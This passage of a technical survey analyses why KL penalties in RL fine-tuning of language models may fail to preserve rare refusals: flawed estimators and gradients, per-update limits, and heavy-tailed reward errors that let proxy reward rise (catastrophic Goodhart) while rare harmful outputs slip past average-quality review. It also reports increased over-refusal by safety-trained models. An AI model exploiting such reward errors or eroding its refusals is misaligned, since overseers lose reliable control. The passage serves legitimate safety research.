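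These probabilities limit how much divergence a single choice needs. Making a token certain takes 1.6 nats if its base probability was 0.2, and 4.6 nats if it was 0.01. But many such changes can add up to a large total. The KL divergence between two distributions is at least twice their JS divergence, so a JS divergence above 0.1 means a KL divergence above 0.2 nats. If the full distributions differ as much as the shortened ones, solutions with an average of 100 such positions would have a total divergence above 20 nats, which is more than it takes to raise compliance with a dangerous request from one in a million to 99%.

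### Swapping tokens between the models

To test how much the changed positions matter, the team had the base model write a solution but took the next token from the trained model wherever the two models' distributions differed by more than a set threshold. After a fixed number of these swaps, the base model finished the solution alone. The reverse experiment put the base model's tokens into the trained model's solutions. The counts below exclude swaps that left the token unchanged.

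| Trained model and test | Base accuracy | Trained accuracy | Trained model's tokens needed to match its accuracy | Base model's tokens needed to undo the gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SimpleRL, AIME 2024 | 8.2% | 25.5% | 38 (3.9% of tokens) | 29 (5.0%) |
| SimpleRL, AIME 2025 | 5.3% | 12.7% | 13 (1.5%) | 31 (4.7%) |
| DAPO, AIME 2024 | 8.2% | 44.8% | 280 (7.8%) | 173 (10.1%) |
| DAPO, AIME 2025 | 5% | 32% | 230 (6.5%) | 181 (9.9%) |

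Swapping about 38 tokens per solution from SimpleRL into the base model's output raised the base model's accuracy on AIME 2024 from 8% to above 25%. Swapping about 29 tokens from the base model into SimpleRL's output was enough to lower SimpleRL's accuracy to the base model's level. On AIME 2025, the base model with 13 swapped tokens scored above 14%, slightly better than SimpleRL, although the gap is less than half a problem on a 30-problem test.

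With enough swaps, the base model's accuracy was bound to approach the trained model's. *Sparse but Critical* includes a proof of this for KL divergence. If every token at a position with divergence above $\varepsilon$ comes from the trained model, then

$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(P_{\text{mix}}\,\|\,P_{\text{RL}})\le\varepsilon\,\mathbb{E}[N_0]$$

where $P_{\text{mix}}$ and $P_{\text{RL}}$ are the distributions of whole solutions from the mixture and from the trained model, and $N_0$ is the number of positions without a swap. The bound follows from the chain rule. The informative result is how few swaps the models needed.

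Accuracy also rose gradually as the team allowed more swaps. Even the first few helped, because every later token depends on them. For SimpleRL on AIME 2024, 38 swaps added about 17 percentage points, or less than half a point each on average. Most of the base model's tokens that spoiled a solution were reasonable choices, and a human reader might have considered some of them interchangeable with the tokens they replaced.

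A refusal can depend on one decisive token, but this experiment gives little evidence that mathematical reasoning does. Accuracy depended on dozens or hundreds of choices, few of which looked important on their own. A developer looking for a single large spike in divergence could therefore miss a substantial change in how a model reasons.

The team also trained a 7-billion-parameter model with more weight on high-divergence tokens, those whose distributions had moved most in recent updates. Average accuracy on three mathematics benchmarks rose from 42.5% with ordinary DAPO to 45.1%. But giving more weight to the tokens that had moved least raised it to 44.9%, so the experiment doesn't establish that training should concentrate on high-divergence tokens.

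### Sparse changes without a KL penalty

DAPO produces sparse changes without a KL penalty, so a developer who finds similar sparsity after training with a penalty can't conclude that the penalty caused it. SimpleRL's changes were sparser still, which the team attributes to its stricter constraints. But the two models had different training data, and SimpleRL improved much less, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of a penalty.

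A more controlled comparison used two 7-billion-parameter models trained with DAPO on the same data. They differed in the upper clip, which limits how far one update can usefully raise a token's probability. Lowering it from 0.28 to 0.2 made the changes sparser but the largest ones larger, so a tighter limit on each update can concentrate divergence in fewer places.

Further training does not always produce sparse changes either. In a version of Qwen2.5-32B trained by supervised fine-tuning, where a model learns to imitate example solutions, divergence was higher throughout the response and many more positions changed substantially.

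Much of the difference probably arises because a model trained with reinforcement learning learns from its own samples. At most positions in a mathematical solution, the base model is already confident of the next token, so it rarely samples an alternative that training could reward. Supervised fine-tuning doesn't have this limit, because its examples can contain tokens the model would rarely choose. Consistent with this explanation, checkpoints from one DAPO run show that divergence grew throughout training, and fastest at the small share of positions where it was already highest.

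### Safety training that reaches further into the response

Safety training can also affect later tokens if its examples cover them. Qi and colleagues trained Llama-2-7B-Chat on 256 safety examples, many of which began with part of a harmful answer and then switched to a refusal. They mixed in ordinary instructions to preserve the model's other behaviour. At later positions in the supplied harmful answers, the retrained model diverged from the base model much more than the original chat model did. When a response began with 10 tokens of a harmful answer, the original chat model continued harmfully 51.5% of the time and the retrained one 2.9%. On a general test of helpfulness, retraining reduced the model's win rate against an older model only from 51.8% to 49.5%.

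A KL penalty would do little to restrain this kind of improvement or to protect it afterwards. Suppose a developer takes the retrained model as the reference and trains it on something else. If the new training weakens the model's ability to recover from a harmful opening, the penalty will hardly increase as long as the model still opens with a refusal, because the lost behaviour belongs to responses that the model almost never writes.

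Ma, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *SHALLOWDEFEND*, gave the decision its own token. Their models first write a short assessment of the user's intent, then "COMPLY" or "REFUSE", and only then a reply. In one version, the model is rewarded for making the right decision for the conversation, provided that a reply follows. They trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and Qwen3-8B on multi-turn conversations, with a KL coefficient of 0.001. Averaged over five safety benchmarks, the share of safe replies rose from 59.9% to 90.4% for Llama and from 46.1% to 93.4% for Qwen. When the models were told to use the format but not trained to, the shares were only 66.3% and 71.8%. The trained models also refused more harmless requests. On one test, the rate of these refusals doubled to 20.4% for Llama and rose from 7.2% to 26.4% for Qwen.

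To separate the effect of training from that of the format, Ma and colleagues compared trained and untrained models given the same instructions. The divergence was spread over the positions where the assessment normally comes, peaked near the usual position of the decision, and then faded. However, they measured it on replies that the original model had written without those instructions. These replies contain no assessment or decision, so the peak doesn't fall on an actual decision token.

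Experiments that directly changed the decision give better evidence that it matters. In 104 held-out conversations, the researchers replaced each model's assessment and decision with their own. When the decision was "REFUSE", even the untrained models always gave safe replies. When it was "COMPLY", the untrained models became much less safe, but the trained ones remained far safer. Training had therefore changed the replies as well as the decision. A KL penalty would barely count the change in replies that follow "COMPLY", because a trained model rarely writes "COMPLY" in response to a harmful request.

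The training in *SAVeR²* (Sun, Liu and colleagues, 2026) changed much more of what the model writes. It rewarded reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, for assessing the danger of a request in their reasoning, producing harmless content, keeping the answer consistent with the reasoning, and giving useful advice. The trained model's divergence from the base model stayed high throughout the response on safety prompts but stayed low on general prompts.

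A lasting change of style would also raise the divergence curve, so the behavioural results are better evidence that this model is safer. For a 7-billion-parameter model, the share of safe responses to a set of adversarial prompts rose from 53.2% to 98.4%. On another benchmark, which also scores the reasoning, the share of responses with safe reasoning rose from 24.6% to 77.9%. Ordinary GRPO with a single safety reward produced safe answers 98.8% of the time on that benchmark but safe reasoning only 27.3% of the time, because the model could work through harmful details before refusing. Accuracy on a standard mathematics test stayed at about 93%.

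A KL penalty does apply to this kind of depth, because the model writes the safety analysis in its ordinary responses. An average divergence of 0.05 nats over 1,000 tokens would add up to 50 nats, far more than for a refusal that depends on its first few words. With a coefficient of 0.001 per nat, which Sun and colleagues used for all but their largest model, those 50 nats would reduce the reward by only 0.05 if the code summed the penalty over tokens. A strict limit on total divergence could prevent this training but still allow training that removes a shallow refusal.

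## How training code charges for a decisive token

A KL penalty acts on a decisive token only through the gradient that the training code computes, which often differs from the gradient of the KL divergence itself. No program can list every possible response, so the code estimates the divergence from the tokens the model wrote, comparing each token's probability under the trained policy with its probability under the reference. With one popular way of using this estimate, the gradient pushes back hardly more on a token that has become a million times more likely than on one that has become ten times more likely.

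### Estimating KL divergence from samples

Let $a$ be the density ratio of a sampled token. In a 2020 blog post, the researcher John Schulman described three estimators that are now in wide use:

$$k_1=\ln a,\qquad k_2=\tfrac12(\ln a)^2,\qquad k_3=\frac1a-1+\ln a$$

The average of $k_1$ over tokens sampled from the policy is the KL divergence by definition. $k_3$ adds the term $1/a-1$ to $k_1$, and this term averages to zero, so the two have the same average. $k_3$ is also never negative and usually varies less than $k_1$. The average of $k_2$ is close to the KL divergence only when the two distributions are similar.

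Suppose the reference model complies with a dangerous request one time in a million, training raises that rate to 90%, and the first token determines whether the model complies. The true KL divergence is then 12.1 nats.

| Estimator | Compliant token sampled | Refusing token sampled | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| $k_1$ | 13.7 | −2.3 | 12.1 |
| $k_2$ | 94.0 | 2.7 | 84.9 |
| $k_3$ | 12.7 | 6.7 | 12.1 |

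The estimates are much less informative early in the change. At 1% compliance the true divergence is 0.082 nats, but 99 samples in 100 are refusals, for which $k_1$ is −0.01 and $k_3$ is 0.00005. A batch without a compliant response gives almost no sign that anything has changed. *Better Estimation of the Kullback–Leibler Divergence Between Language Models* (Amini, Vieira and Cotterell, 2025) notes that the simple estimator has high variance and can return a negative number.

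### From an estimate to a gradient

PPO for RLHF typically subtracts the KL estimate from the reward and treats it as a fixed number. GRPO instead adds the $k_3$ estimate to the loss as a separate term and differentiates through it.

Tang and Munos (2025), in *On a few pitfalls in KL divergence gradient estimation for RL*, show that a correct estimate of the divergence need not have a correct gradient. The policy affects the average of an estimate $K$ in two ways, because it determines which tokens the program samples and also appears in the formula for $K$. The full gradient therefore has two parts:

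$$\nabla\,\mathbb{E}_\pi[K]=\mathbb{E}_\pi[\nabla K]+\mathbb{E}_\pi[K\,\nabla\ln\pi]$$

Adding $K$ to the loss gives only the first part of the gradient, because automatic differentiation cannot pass through the sampling step. Subtracting $K$ from the reward gives only the second part.

For $k_1$, the first part averages to zero. Subtracting $k_1$ from the reward is therefore exactly right, while adding it to the loss contributes only noise. In *Rethinking KL Regularization in RLHF*, Liu, Liu and colleagues (2025) trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model with $k_1$ in the loss and a coefficient of 0.5. The training curves were nearly indistinguishable from those of a run with no penalty.

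The derivative of $k_2$ is $\ln a\,\nabla\ln\pi$, which gives the correct gradient for a single choice even though $k_2$ is a poor estimate of the divergence. The derivative of $k_3$ is $(1-1/a)\,\nabla\ln\pi$, which averages to the gradient of $D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi_{\text{ref}}\,\|\,\pi)$, the divergence in the reverse direction. Tang and Munos call this effect incidental because it comes entirely from the term $1/a-1$. Multiplying that term by any constant would leave the average estimate unchanged but scale the penalty by the same constant.

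For the compliant token in the example, the correct gradient has a coefficient of 13.7, but the $k_3$ loss has a coefficient of 1.0. Liu and colleagues point out that the correct coefficient keeps growing with $\ln a$, while the $k_3$ coefficient levels off at 1. A training log could show the right divergence, 12.1 nats, while the penalty discouraged compliance with less than a tenth of the intended strength.

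Subtracting $k_3$ from the reward causes a different problem. In the example, it gives refusals a penalty of 6.7, although the true penalty would add 2.3 to their reward. Compliance still gets a larger penalty, 12.7. But if refusals fell to 0.1% of responses, each would get a penalty of 992, which would make refusals even rarer. This may help explain why training with $k_3$ in the reward collapsed partly or completely at every coefficient tested in *A Comedy of Estimators*. The paper itself attributes the collapse to the bias and variance of the gradient.

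In the same experiments, training was stable with either $k_1$ in the reward or $k_3$ in the loss, but $k_1$ in the reward performed better. At a coefficient of 0.05, its relative advantage for Qwen2.5-7B averaged 6% on mathematics and 19% on college science. For Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct the gains were 16% and 4%. These tests measure general ability, so they don't show how well either method restrains a rare behaviour.

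### Where training settles

The choice between complying and refusing shows the difference most clearly. Suppose complying earns $r$ more than refusing, and the reference complies with probability $p$. With the true KL gradient, training settles at the optimal policy, where the log-odds of compliance have moved by $r/\beta$. With $k_3$ in the loss and fresh samples, it settles instead at the rate $q$ for which

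$$r=\beta\,\frac{q-p}{q(1-q)}$$

When $p$ is small and $\beta$ is below $r$, the solution is close to $q=1-\beta/r$, which doesn't depend on $p$. This two-choice result is an original derivation. It agrees with Tang and Munos, who give the general optimum for the reverse-direction penalty as $\beta\,\pi_{\text{ref}}/(\lambda-r)$, where $r$ is each response's reward and $\lambda$ is a constant that makes the probabilities sum to one.

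With $r=1$ and a reference compliance rate of one in a million, training settles at these rates:

| Coefficient $\beta$ | True KL gradient | $k_3$ in the loss |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.6 in a million | 2 in a million |
| 0.5 | 7.4 in a million | 50% |
| 0.1 | 2.2% | 90% |
| 0.05 | 99.8% | 95% |

If the reference complied only one time in a billion, the true gradient at $\beta=0.1$ would limit compliance to 22 in a million. With $k_3$ in the loss, compliance would still reach 90%, so making the reference a thousand times safer would not lower the final rate.

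At 90% compliance and $\beta=0.1$, the penalty cancels the reward's push on both kinds of response. The average reward is 0.9, so a compliant response scores 0.1 above average, and the penalty pushes it down by 0.1 × 1. A refusal scores 0.9 below average, and the penalty pushes it up by 0.1 × 9. The reference probability of compliance enters only through $1/a$, which is already almost zero. Compliance stops rising because refusals have become ten times rarer than under the reference.

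This also explains the last row of the table, where the $k_3$ loss preserves more refusals than the true gradient does. The reverse-direction divergence heavily penalises losing a behaviour the reference usually shows, but only lightly penalises gaining one it almost never shows. This is the opposite of what a developer worried about rare dangerous outputs needs.

The calculation assumes that training samples the behaviour often enough to reinforce it and that the gap in reward is fixed. But GRPO's normalization turns a gap of 1 into about $1/\sqrt{q(1-q)}$, as Mroueh showed. Putting that gap into the $k_3$ balance gives $q\approx1/(1+\beta^2)$ for a rare behaviour. In large groups, compliance would then settle near 99% at $\beta=0.1$, and at 50% even at $\beta=1$.

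In ordinary training the two gradients can give similar results. Tang and Munos trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama model on mathematics with $\beta=0.001$ and found that both gave similar rewards for the same divergence. They suggest that the policy stayed close enough to the reference for the two directions of KL divergence to be nearly equal. The two directions are nearly equal when density ratios are near 1, but not when a refusal has turned into 90% compliance. In that case the usual direction gives 12.1 nats and the reverse gives 2.3. When they trained the 8-billion-parameter model to match a 70-billion-parameter one, starting far from the target, the correct token-level gradient reduced the usual divergence, but the $k_3$ loss reduced it only slightly.

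### What an early token does to later ones

Even a correct gradient for each token can be wrong for the response as a whole. An early token changes the text that follows, and so changes how much divergence the later tokens will add. The full gradient therefore gives token $t$ the coefficient

$$\beta\sum_{s\ge t}\ln a_s$$

which covers its own log ratio and those of all later tokens. A loss computed separately at each position keeps only the term $s=t$. Tang and Munos found losses of this kind in open-source training libraries, including TRL and Open Instruct.

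If training has not changed the text that follows a decisive token, the later log ratios are zero and the token-level loss misses nothing. But suppose training has also changed what the model writes after it complies, so that those continuations diverge from the reference by 10 nats, while refusals read as before. With $r=1$ and $\beta=0.1$, the later divergence adds a penalty of 1, which cancels the reward gained by complying. The full gradient would therefore leave compliance at one in a million. A correct token-level gradient ignores the later penalty when it adjusts the first token, and would let compliance reach 2.2%. A token-level $k_3$ loss would let it reach 90%, and all three runs would report the same $\beta$.

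The token-level loss pushes each later token back toward the reference, but it does not discourage the model from entering the altered text in the first place. The decisive token determines whether the model enters it.

The equivalence between $k_1$ in the reward and $k_2$ in the loss has the same limit. Liu and colleagues prove the equivalence by treating the whole response as a single action. If the code computes $k_2$ token by token, it again leaves out the effect on later tokens.

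*Future-KL Regularized GRPO* (Yao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) restores the missing terms. For each token, it adds up the log ratios from that token to the end of the response and subtracts $\beta$ times the sum from the token's advantage, which is the normalized reward that GRPO uses. On a 30-billion-parameter model, this raised the share of 2024 AIME problems solved at least once in 16 attempts from 51.3% with the usual $k_3$ loss to 63.9%. On a 4-billion-parameter model, it lowered the share from 46.5% to 41.1%. The correction follows from the mathematics, but the experiments did not test whether it preserves rare refusals.

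Subtracting the total KL estimate from the reward also accounts for later tokens, but it can work badly with GRPO's normalization. Yao and colleagues tried it on three models, and all three runs collapsed. *A Comedy of Estimators* found training stable with $k_1$ in the reward, using a method that does not divide rewards by their standard deviation. That division probably causes much of the problem. If every response in a group is correct, their adjusted rewards differ only in the KL term, and dividing by the standard deviation cancels $\beta$, so even a tiny $\beta$ produces a full-sized training signal.

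### Clipping and averaging over length

Some training code clips the log ratio to between $-\tau$ and $\tau$ so that a few extreme samples can't destabilize training. Lowering $\tau$ reduces sampling noise, but it also moves the objective away from the unclipped one, and more data does not remove that difference. *Generalisation of RLHF under Reward Shift and Clipped KL Regularisation* (Tang, Chen and He, 2026) analyses this trade-off.

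The mismatch matters most for changes that a penalty should discourage. Making compliance certain takes 13.8 nats, which at $\beta=0.1$ gives a penalty of 1.38, more than the 1 unit of reward gained. With $\tau=5$ the penalty is only 0.5, and the best policy under the clipped objective complies more than 99% of the time. If the code clips each token separately, clipping mainly reduces the penalty on decisive tokens, since the same 13.8 nats spread evenly over ten tokens would stay below the threshold. If it clips the total for a response, divergence beyond $\tau$ adds no penalty.

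GRPO's standard formula divides both the reward term and the KL term by the number of tokens in the response. Averaging over length therefore shrinks both terms by the same factor at a decisive token, so the balance between them stays the same.

The balance between the reward and the KL penalty changes if the code subtracts the mean KL per token from a reward that isn't divided by length. Over 1,000 tokens, a coefficient of 0.1 on the mean is equivalent to 0.0001 on the total KL. The policy can lower the penalty further by writing more text that matches the reference. A developer therefore can't interpret a published coefficient without knowing whether the code sums or averages the KL.

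### Limits on each update

A limit on each update does not cap the total change, because each update is measured from the current policy. Zhu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) argue in *The Path Not Taken* that training on the model's own samples imposes such a limit, a "one-step KL leash", even when $\beta=0$.

Suppose each update raises the probability of compliance by 20%, a common setting for PPO's clip. Compliance then goes from one in a million to about one half in 72 updates. Each updated policy diverges from the previous one by at most about 0.014 nats, and the 72 divergences add up to less than 0.1 nats. Yet the final policy diverges from the original by 6.2 nats. This is much larger than the sum because each update is measured against a policy that already complies more often than the original. A run of thousands of updates has more than enough steps for this to happen.

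PPO's clip can fail to limit a token's change even within a single update. It removes the incentive to push a well-scoring token further, but Li and colleagues point out that it does nothing when a badly scoring token has become much likelier. They propose discarding any response in which the next-token divergence exceeds a threshold at any position. Because this test uses the maximum rather than the average, it would catch a sudden change in a decisive token. It would miss the gradual change above if the divergence in each step stayed below the threshold.

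Training often reuses responses from a slightly earlier policy, which complicates the penalty too, because the code must reweight those responses to get the right average. Liu and colleagues note that PPO's reweighting also applies to a KL term in the reward, but a separate KL term in the loss usually has no reweighting. *On the Design of KL-Regularized Policy Gradient Algorithms for LLM Reasoning* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) addresses what weights each version needs. In *A Comedy of Estimators*, using either $k_1$ in the reward or $k_3$ in the loss stabilized training that was unstable on old samples without a penalty, although neither gave an exact gradient on those samples.

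Recent training recipes increasingly rely on limits of this kind. According to Lambert's *Lecture 10* (2026), the recipes for the Chinese models GLM-5 and Kimi K3 have no KL penalty toward a reference model. They instead exclude tokens whose probabilities differ too much between the policy that generated them and the policy being trained. When agents use tools over many turns, this mismatch is a more urgent source of instability than distance from the starting model. In TMax, a recipe for agents that work in a computer terminal, a small KL penalty made collapses less severe but lowered the reward, and the final version dropped it. These limits may keep training stable, but they do not penalize the loss of a refusal over many updates.

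Resetting the reference weakens a penalty in a similar way. With $k_3$ in the loss, $r=1$ and $\beta=0.1$, the first round of training leaves refusals at 10%. If the developer then makes the trained model the new reference and continues training, refusals settle at 0.9%.

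## Why rare extreme rewards defeat a KL limit

A KL limit restricts how often a policy can produce a rare response, but not how much reward that response earns. With a limit of 0.01 nats, a response that the reference policy produces one time in a billion can reach a rate of about 0.08%. This raises the average reward by about 0.0008 if the response earns 1 unit of reward, and by about 800 if it earns a million. Larger rewards are usually rarer, and making rarer responses common takes more divergence, so the effect on average reward depends on whether the reward or the divergence grows faster. Kwa and colleagues proved that the reward grows faster when its distribution is heavy-tailed, so a policy can reach an arbitrarily high expected reward under any KL limit above zero.

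### Heavy and light tails

Let $\bar F(x)$ be the probability that a response from the reference policy earns more than $x$. The reward is heavy-tailed if

$$\lim_{x\to\infty}e^{ax}\,\bar F(x)=\infty\quad\text{for every } a>0$$

In words, the chance of a very large reward falls more slowly than any exponential. Taking logarithms gives an equivalent condition:

$$\frac{\ln(1/\bar F(x))}{x}\to 0$$

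The numerator is the KL divergence needed to earn more than $x$ every time. So a heavy tail means the divergence needed per unit of reward shrinks towards zero as rewards get larger. A reward is light-tailed if $\bar F(x)\le Ce^{-ax}$ for some positive $a$ and $C$. In that case, the divergence needed per unit of reward doesn't fall much below $a$ for large rewards.

| Reward under the reference | Tail | Nats to always exceed 1,000 | Nats to always exceed 1 million |
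|---|---|---|---|
| Pareto, $\bar F(x)=x^{-3}$ | Heavy | 20.7 | 41.4 |
| Weibull, $\bar F(x)=e^{-\sqrt{x}}$ | Heavy | 31.6 | 1,000 |
| Exponential, mean 1.5 | Light | 667 | 667,000 |
| Gaussian, mean 1.5, standard deviation 0.87 | Light | 665,000 | 667 billion |

Making the reward a thousand times larger only doubles the divergence for the Pareto distribution, but multiplies it by a thousand for the exponential and by a million for the Gaussian. A heavy-tailed distribution can still have a finite mean, variance and higher moments, as the Weibull distribution in the table does.

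### The proof for a single reward distribution

Kwa and colleagues prove (Theorem 1) that if a distribution $Q$ is heavy-tailed with a finite mean, then for any target $M$ and any $\varepsilon>0$ there is a distribution $P$ with a mean above $M$ and $D_{\mathrm{KL}}(P\,\|\,Q)<\varepsilon$.

To prove this, shift the rewards so that their mean under $Q$ is zero. Choose a positive number $c > M$ and a threshold $t > c$. Let $P_t$ give rewards above $t$ a total probability of $c/t$, without changing the relative odds within each side of the threshold. This multiplies every probability above $t$ by $(c/t)/\bar F(t)$ and every other probability by $(1-c/t)/(1-\bar F(t))$.

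The change moves an amount of probability $c/t-\bar F(t)$ from below the threshold to above it. Rewards above $t$ average more than $t$, and the rest average zero or less, so the new mean is greater than

$$t\left(\frac{c}{t}-\bar F(t)\right)=c-t\,\bar F(t)$$

The last term vanishes as $t$ grows, because rewards above $t$ contribute at least $t\bar F(t)$ to the mean under $Q$, and that contribution must shrink to zero if the mean is finite. So the mean of $P_t$ exceeds $M$ for large enough $t$.

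Since the relative odds within each side stay the same, the divergence is exactly the two-outcome formula:

$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(P_t\,\|\,Q)=\frac{c}{t}\ln\frac{c/t}{\bar F(t)}+\left(1-\frac{c}{t}\right)\ln\frac{1-c/t}{1-\bar F(t)}$$

The second term is negative once $c/t$ exceeds $\bar F(t)$, which happens for every large $t$. Because $c/t$ is less than 1, the first term is smaller than

$$\frac{c}{t}\ln\frac{1}{\bar F(t)}=c\cdot\frac{\ln(1/\bar F(t))}{t}$$

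The fraction on the right goes to zero for a heavy tail, so the divergence also goes to zero while the mean stays above $M$. This completes the proof.

### A Pareto example

The Pareto distribution in the table has a minimum of 1 and a mean of 1.5. Its rewards above any threshold $t$ average $1.5t$. The changes below use the construction from the proof.

| Threshold | Chance under the reference | New chance | New mean reward | KL divergence |
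|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | $10^{-9}$ | 1% | 16.5 | 0.15 nats |
| 1 million | $10^{-18}$ | 0.001% | 16.5 | 0.0003 nats |
| 1 trillion | $10^{-36}$ | 0.0001% | 1.5 million | 0.00007 nats |

In the first row, the divergence is $0.01\ln(0.01/10^{-9})+0.99\ln 0.99$, or 0.161 − 0.010. The second row reaches the same mean with about a five-hundredth of the divergence, because the policy gets a reward a thousand times larger a thousand times less often. The logarithm grows from 16 to 30, but this is small compared with the thousandfold drop in probability. In the third row, the mean is far higher and the divergence is even lower.

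If the reward is light-tailed, a small KL divergence cannot raise its mean much. Raising the mean of an exponential distribution from 1.5 to 16.5 requires a KL divergence of at least 7.6 nats. The same increase requires at least 150 nats for a Gaussian with the same mean and standard deviation as the Pareto distribution.

A reviewer would find it hard to tell the policy in the second row from the reference by reading its output. Only about one in 100,000 responses is extreme, so someone who read 1,000 of them would have about a 1% chance of seeing one. Recording the largest rewards during training would make the change much easier to detect, because a reward of a million stands out among rewards near 1.5.

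*Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) gives an example for Weibull rewards that needs no threshold. A program draws $n$ values, returns the largest with a small probability of $1/\ln n$, and otherwise returns one at random. The paper measures how much the program's choice depends on the values using the mutual information between them, which is a KL divergence. For the Weibull distribution in the table, going from a million draws to a trillion raises the mean returned value from about 17 to 31, while the mutual information rises only from 0.74 to 0.84 nats. With more draws, the mean grows without limit, but the mutual information never exceeds 1 nat. How fast the mean grows depends greatly on the kind of heavy tail, since a trillion draws from the Pareto distribution would typically include a value near 10,000.

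### Why light tails behave differently

If the reward is light-tailed, a limit on KL divergence also limits the mean reward, and the possible gain goes to zero with the divergence. This is Theorem 2 of Kwa and colleagues. A short proof starts from the penalized objective, which can never exceed $\beta\log Z$. Measuring rewards from their reference mean $m$ and rearranging gives, for every policy and every $\beta>0$,

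$$\mathbb{E}_\pi[U]-m\;\le\;\beta\,D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}})+\beta\ln\mathbb{E}_{\pi_{\text{ref}}}\big[e^{(U-m)/\beta}\big]$$

Here $\beta$ is chosen to make the bound tight, and the bound holds whether or not the policy was trained with a penalty. For a light-tailed reward, the second term is finite when $\beta$ is large and goes to zero as $\beta$ grows. A small enough divergence therefore guarantees a small gain, because we can choose a $\beta$ that makes the second term small and then a divergence that makes the first term small at that $\beta$. For a heavy-tailed reward, the second term is infinite at every $\beta$, so the inequality puts no limit on the gain.

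For a Gaussian reward with standard deviation $\sigma$, the second term equals $\sigma^2/2\beta$. Choosing the best $\beta$ then gives

$$\mathbb{E}_\pi[U]-m\le\sigma\sqrt{2\,D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}})}$$

A Gaussian reward can rise by at most about 0.55 standard deviations with a KL budget of 0.15 nats, and by about 0.024 with 0.0003 nats, the budgets for the two smallest thresholds in the Pareto example. In *Information Theoretic Guarantees For Policy Alignment In Large Language Models*, Mroueh (2024) proves the same bound for any reward whose tails are no heavier than a Gaussian's, including every bounded reward. Earlier experiments had found that rewards grow with roughly the square root of the divergence. Mroueh attributes this to the bound, which no training algorithm can exceed.

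The optimal policy reaches the ceiling when the reward is Gaussian. Monteiro Paes, Mackraz and colleagues (2026), in *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment*, show that the optimal policy's gain equals $\beta$ times the sum of the KL divergences in both directions. For a Gaussian reward, each divergence equals $\sigma^2/(2\beta^2)$, so the gain is $\sigma^2/\beta$, which matches the square-root formula.

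For reward tails between the Gaussian and the exponential, Mroueh adds a term proportional to the KL divergence, so the reward can grow faster than the square root of the divergence, but a KL limit still bounds it. He suggests that a reference model whose rewards have heavier tails would raise the upper bound on improvement. That would help if the extra tail came from excellent responses, but if it came from reward error, the policy could gain more from error per nat of divergence.

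### From rewards to language models

The construction in Theorem 1 changes the probabilities of rewards directly, but a language model can change them only through the probabilities of tokens. Theorem 3 of Kwa and colleagues extends the result to policies. If the reference policy's rewards are heavy-tailed with a finite mean, then for any $M$ and any $\varepsilon > 0$, some policy has an expected reward above $M$ and a KL divergence below $\varepsilon$.

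The proof relies on two features of text generation. First, writing a token always adds exactly that token to the text. Second, the reward depends only on the finished text, and only one sequence of tokens leads to each text. We can therefore work backwards from the desired distribution of responses.

As in Theorem 1, we can multiply the probability of every response that earns more than $t$ by one factor and that of every other response by another. The mix of responses within each group stays the same, so the divergence is no larger than in Theorem 1. The policy can carry out this reweighting one token at a time, just as it would to make compliance more common, by favouring each token according to how much it raises the chance of a final reward above $t$.

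The theorem averages the divergence over positions in the response, but its proof bounds the sum, so the result also holds for a budget on the whole response. A budget averaged over prompts gives no more protection, because heavy-tailed rewards on one rare prompt can raise the average reward without limit.

Some of the theorem's conditions may fail in practice. For example, a real network might be unable to estimate from each partial response how likely an extreme reward is. The theorem also doesn't directly cover agents in unpredictable environments. If a trading agent's largest rewards come from market jumps it can't influence, changing its choices won't make those jumps more common.

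A language model with a limited response length has a finite number of possible responses, so its reward is bounded and, strictly speaking, cannot be heavy-tailed. Kwa and colleagues treat a reward as effectively heavy-tailed if its largest values are big enough and a heavy-tailed distribution fits it well over its actual range. Suppose the Pareto reward is capped at a million. A KL budget of 0.001 nats still lets the mean rise from 1.5 to at least 34.

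### High proxy reward with no gain in utility

Corollary 1 of Kwa and colleagues gives conditions under which the proxy reward $U$ can grow without the true utility $V$ growing with it. Suppose that $V$ is light-tailed under the reference policy and that the reward error $X$ makes $U=V+X$ heavy-tailed. By Theorem 3, there are policies whose expected $U$ grows without limit while their KL divergence from the reference goes to zero. By Theorem 2, the expected $V$ of those policies approaches a value no higher than the reference's. Kwa and colleagues call this catastrophic Goodhart, after Goodhart's law, which holds that a measure stops being a good measure when people make it a target.

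For example, let the utility $V$ be Gaussian with a standard deviation of 1 and let the error $X$ follow the Pareto distribution. Raising the probability that $X > 10^6$ to $10^{-5}$ adds about 15 to the average proxy reward and produces a KL divergence of only 0.0003 nats. At that divergence, the average utility can change by at most 0.024, whatever the relationship between utility and error. None of the three theorems requires the two to be independent.

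In the corollary, "catastrophic" means that average utility doesn't improve at all. The rare responses may be much worse than ordinary ones. If the responses with the largest errors were also the least useful, the policy in this example would give answers almost nine standard deviations below average once in 100,000 times, compared with once in $10^{18}$ for the reference. Average utility would fall by only about 0.00009 standard deviations, so a test of average quality would almost certainly miss the change. Yet a service that answered a million requests a day would produce about ten such responses in that time.

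The limit on $V$ also depends on $V$ being light-tailed. If very harmful outcomes give utility a heavy lower tail, average utility can fall arbitrarily far even when the KL divergence is small, for the same reason that a heavy-tailed reward can rise.

### No penalty coefficient is large enough

Raising $\beta$ does not solve the problem. For the policies $P_t$ in the proof, the penalized objective is at least

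$$c-t\,\bar F(t)-\beta\,D_{\mathrm{KL}}(P_t\,\|\,Q)$$

Both subtracted terms go to zero as $t$ grows, for any $\beta$. The objective can therefore get arbitrarily close to $c$, and since $c$ can be any number, the objective has no finite maximum. With a coefficient of 1,000 units of reward per nat, the penalty on the Pareto policy with a mean of 1.5 million would be only about 0.07.

The formula for the optimal policy fails for the same reason. Its normalizer $Z$, the reference average of $e^{U/\beta}$, is infinite for a heavy-tailed reward at every $\beta$, so no optimal policy exists. This can be hard to notice in practice because the average over any finite sample is finite. Monteiro Paes and colleagues estimate the best possible reward gain from samples of the reference model, and their proof that the estimate converges requires a finite $Z$. If $Z$ is infinite, the calculation still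 returns a number, but there is no true value for it to approach.

A KL penalty can also fail when the reward has light tails. An exponential reward with a mean of 1.5 has a finite $Z$ only if $\beta$ is greater than 1.5, while a Gaussian reward has a finite $Z$ at every $\beta$. A hard KL limit keeps the mean reward finite in both cases.

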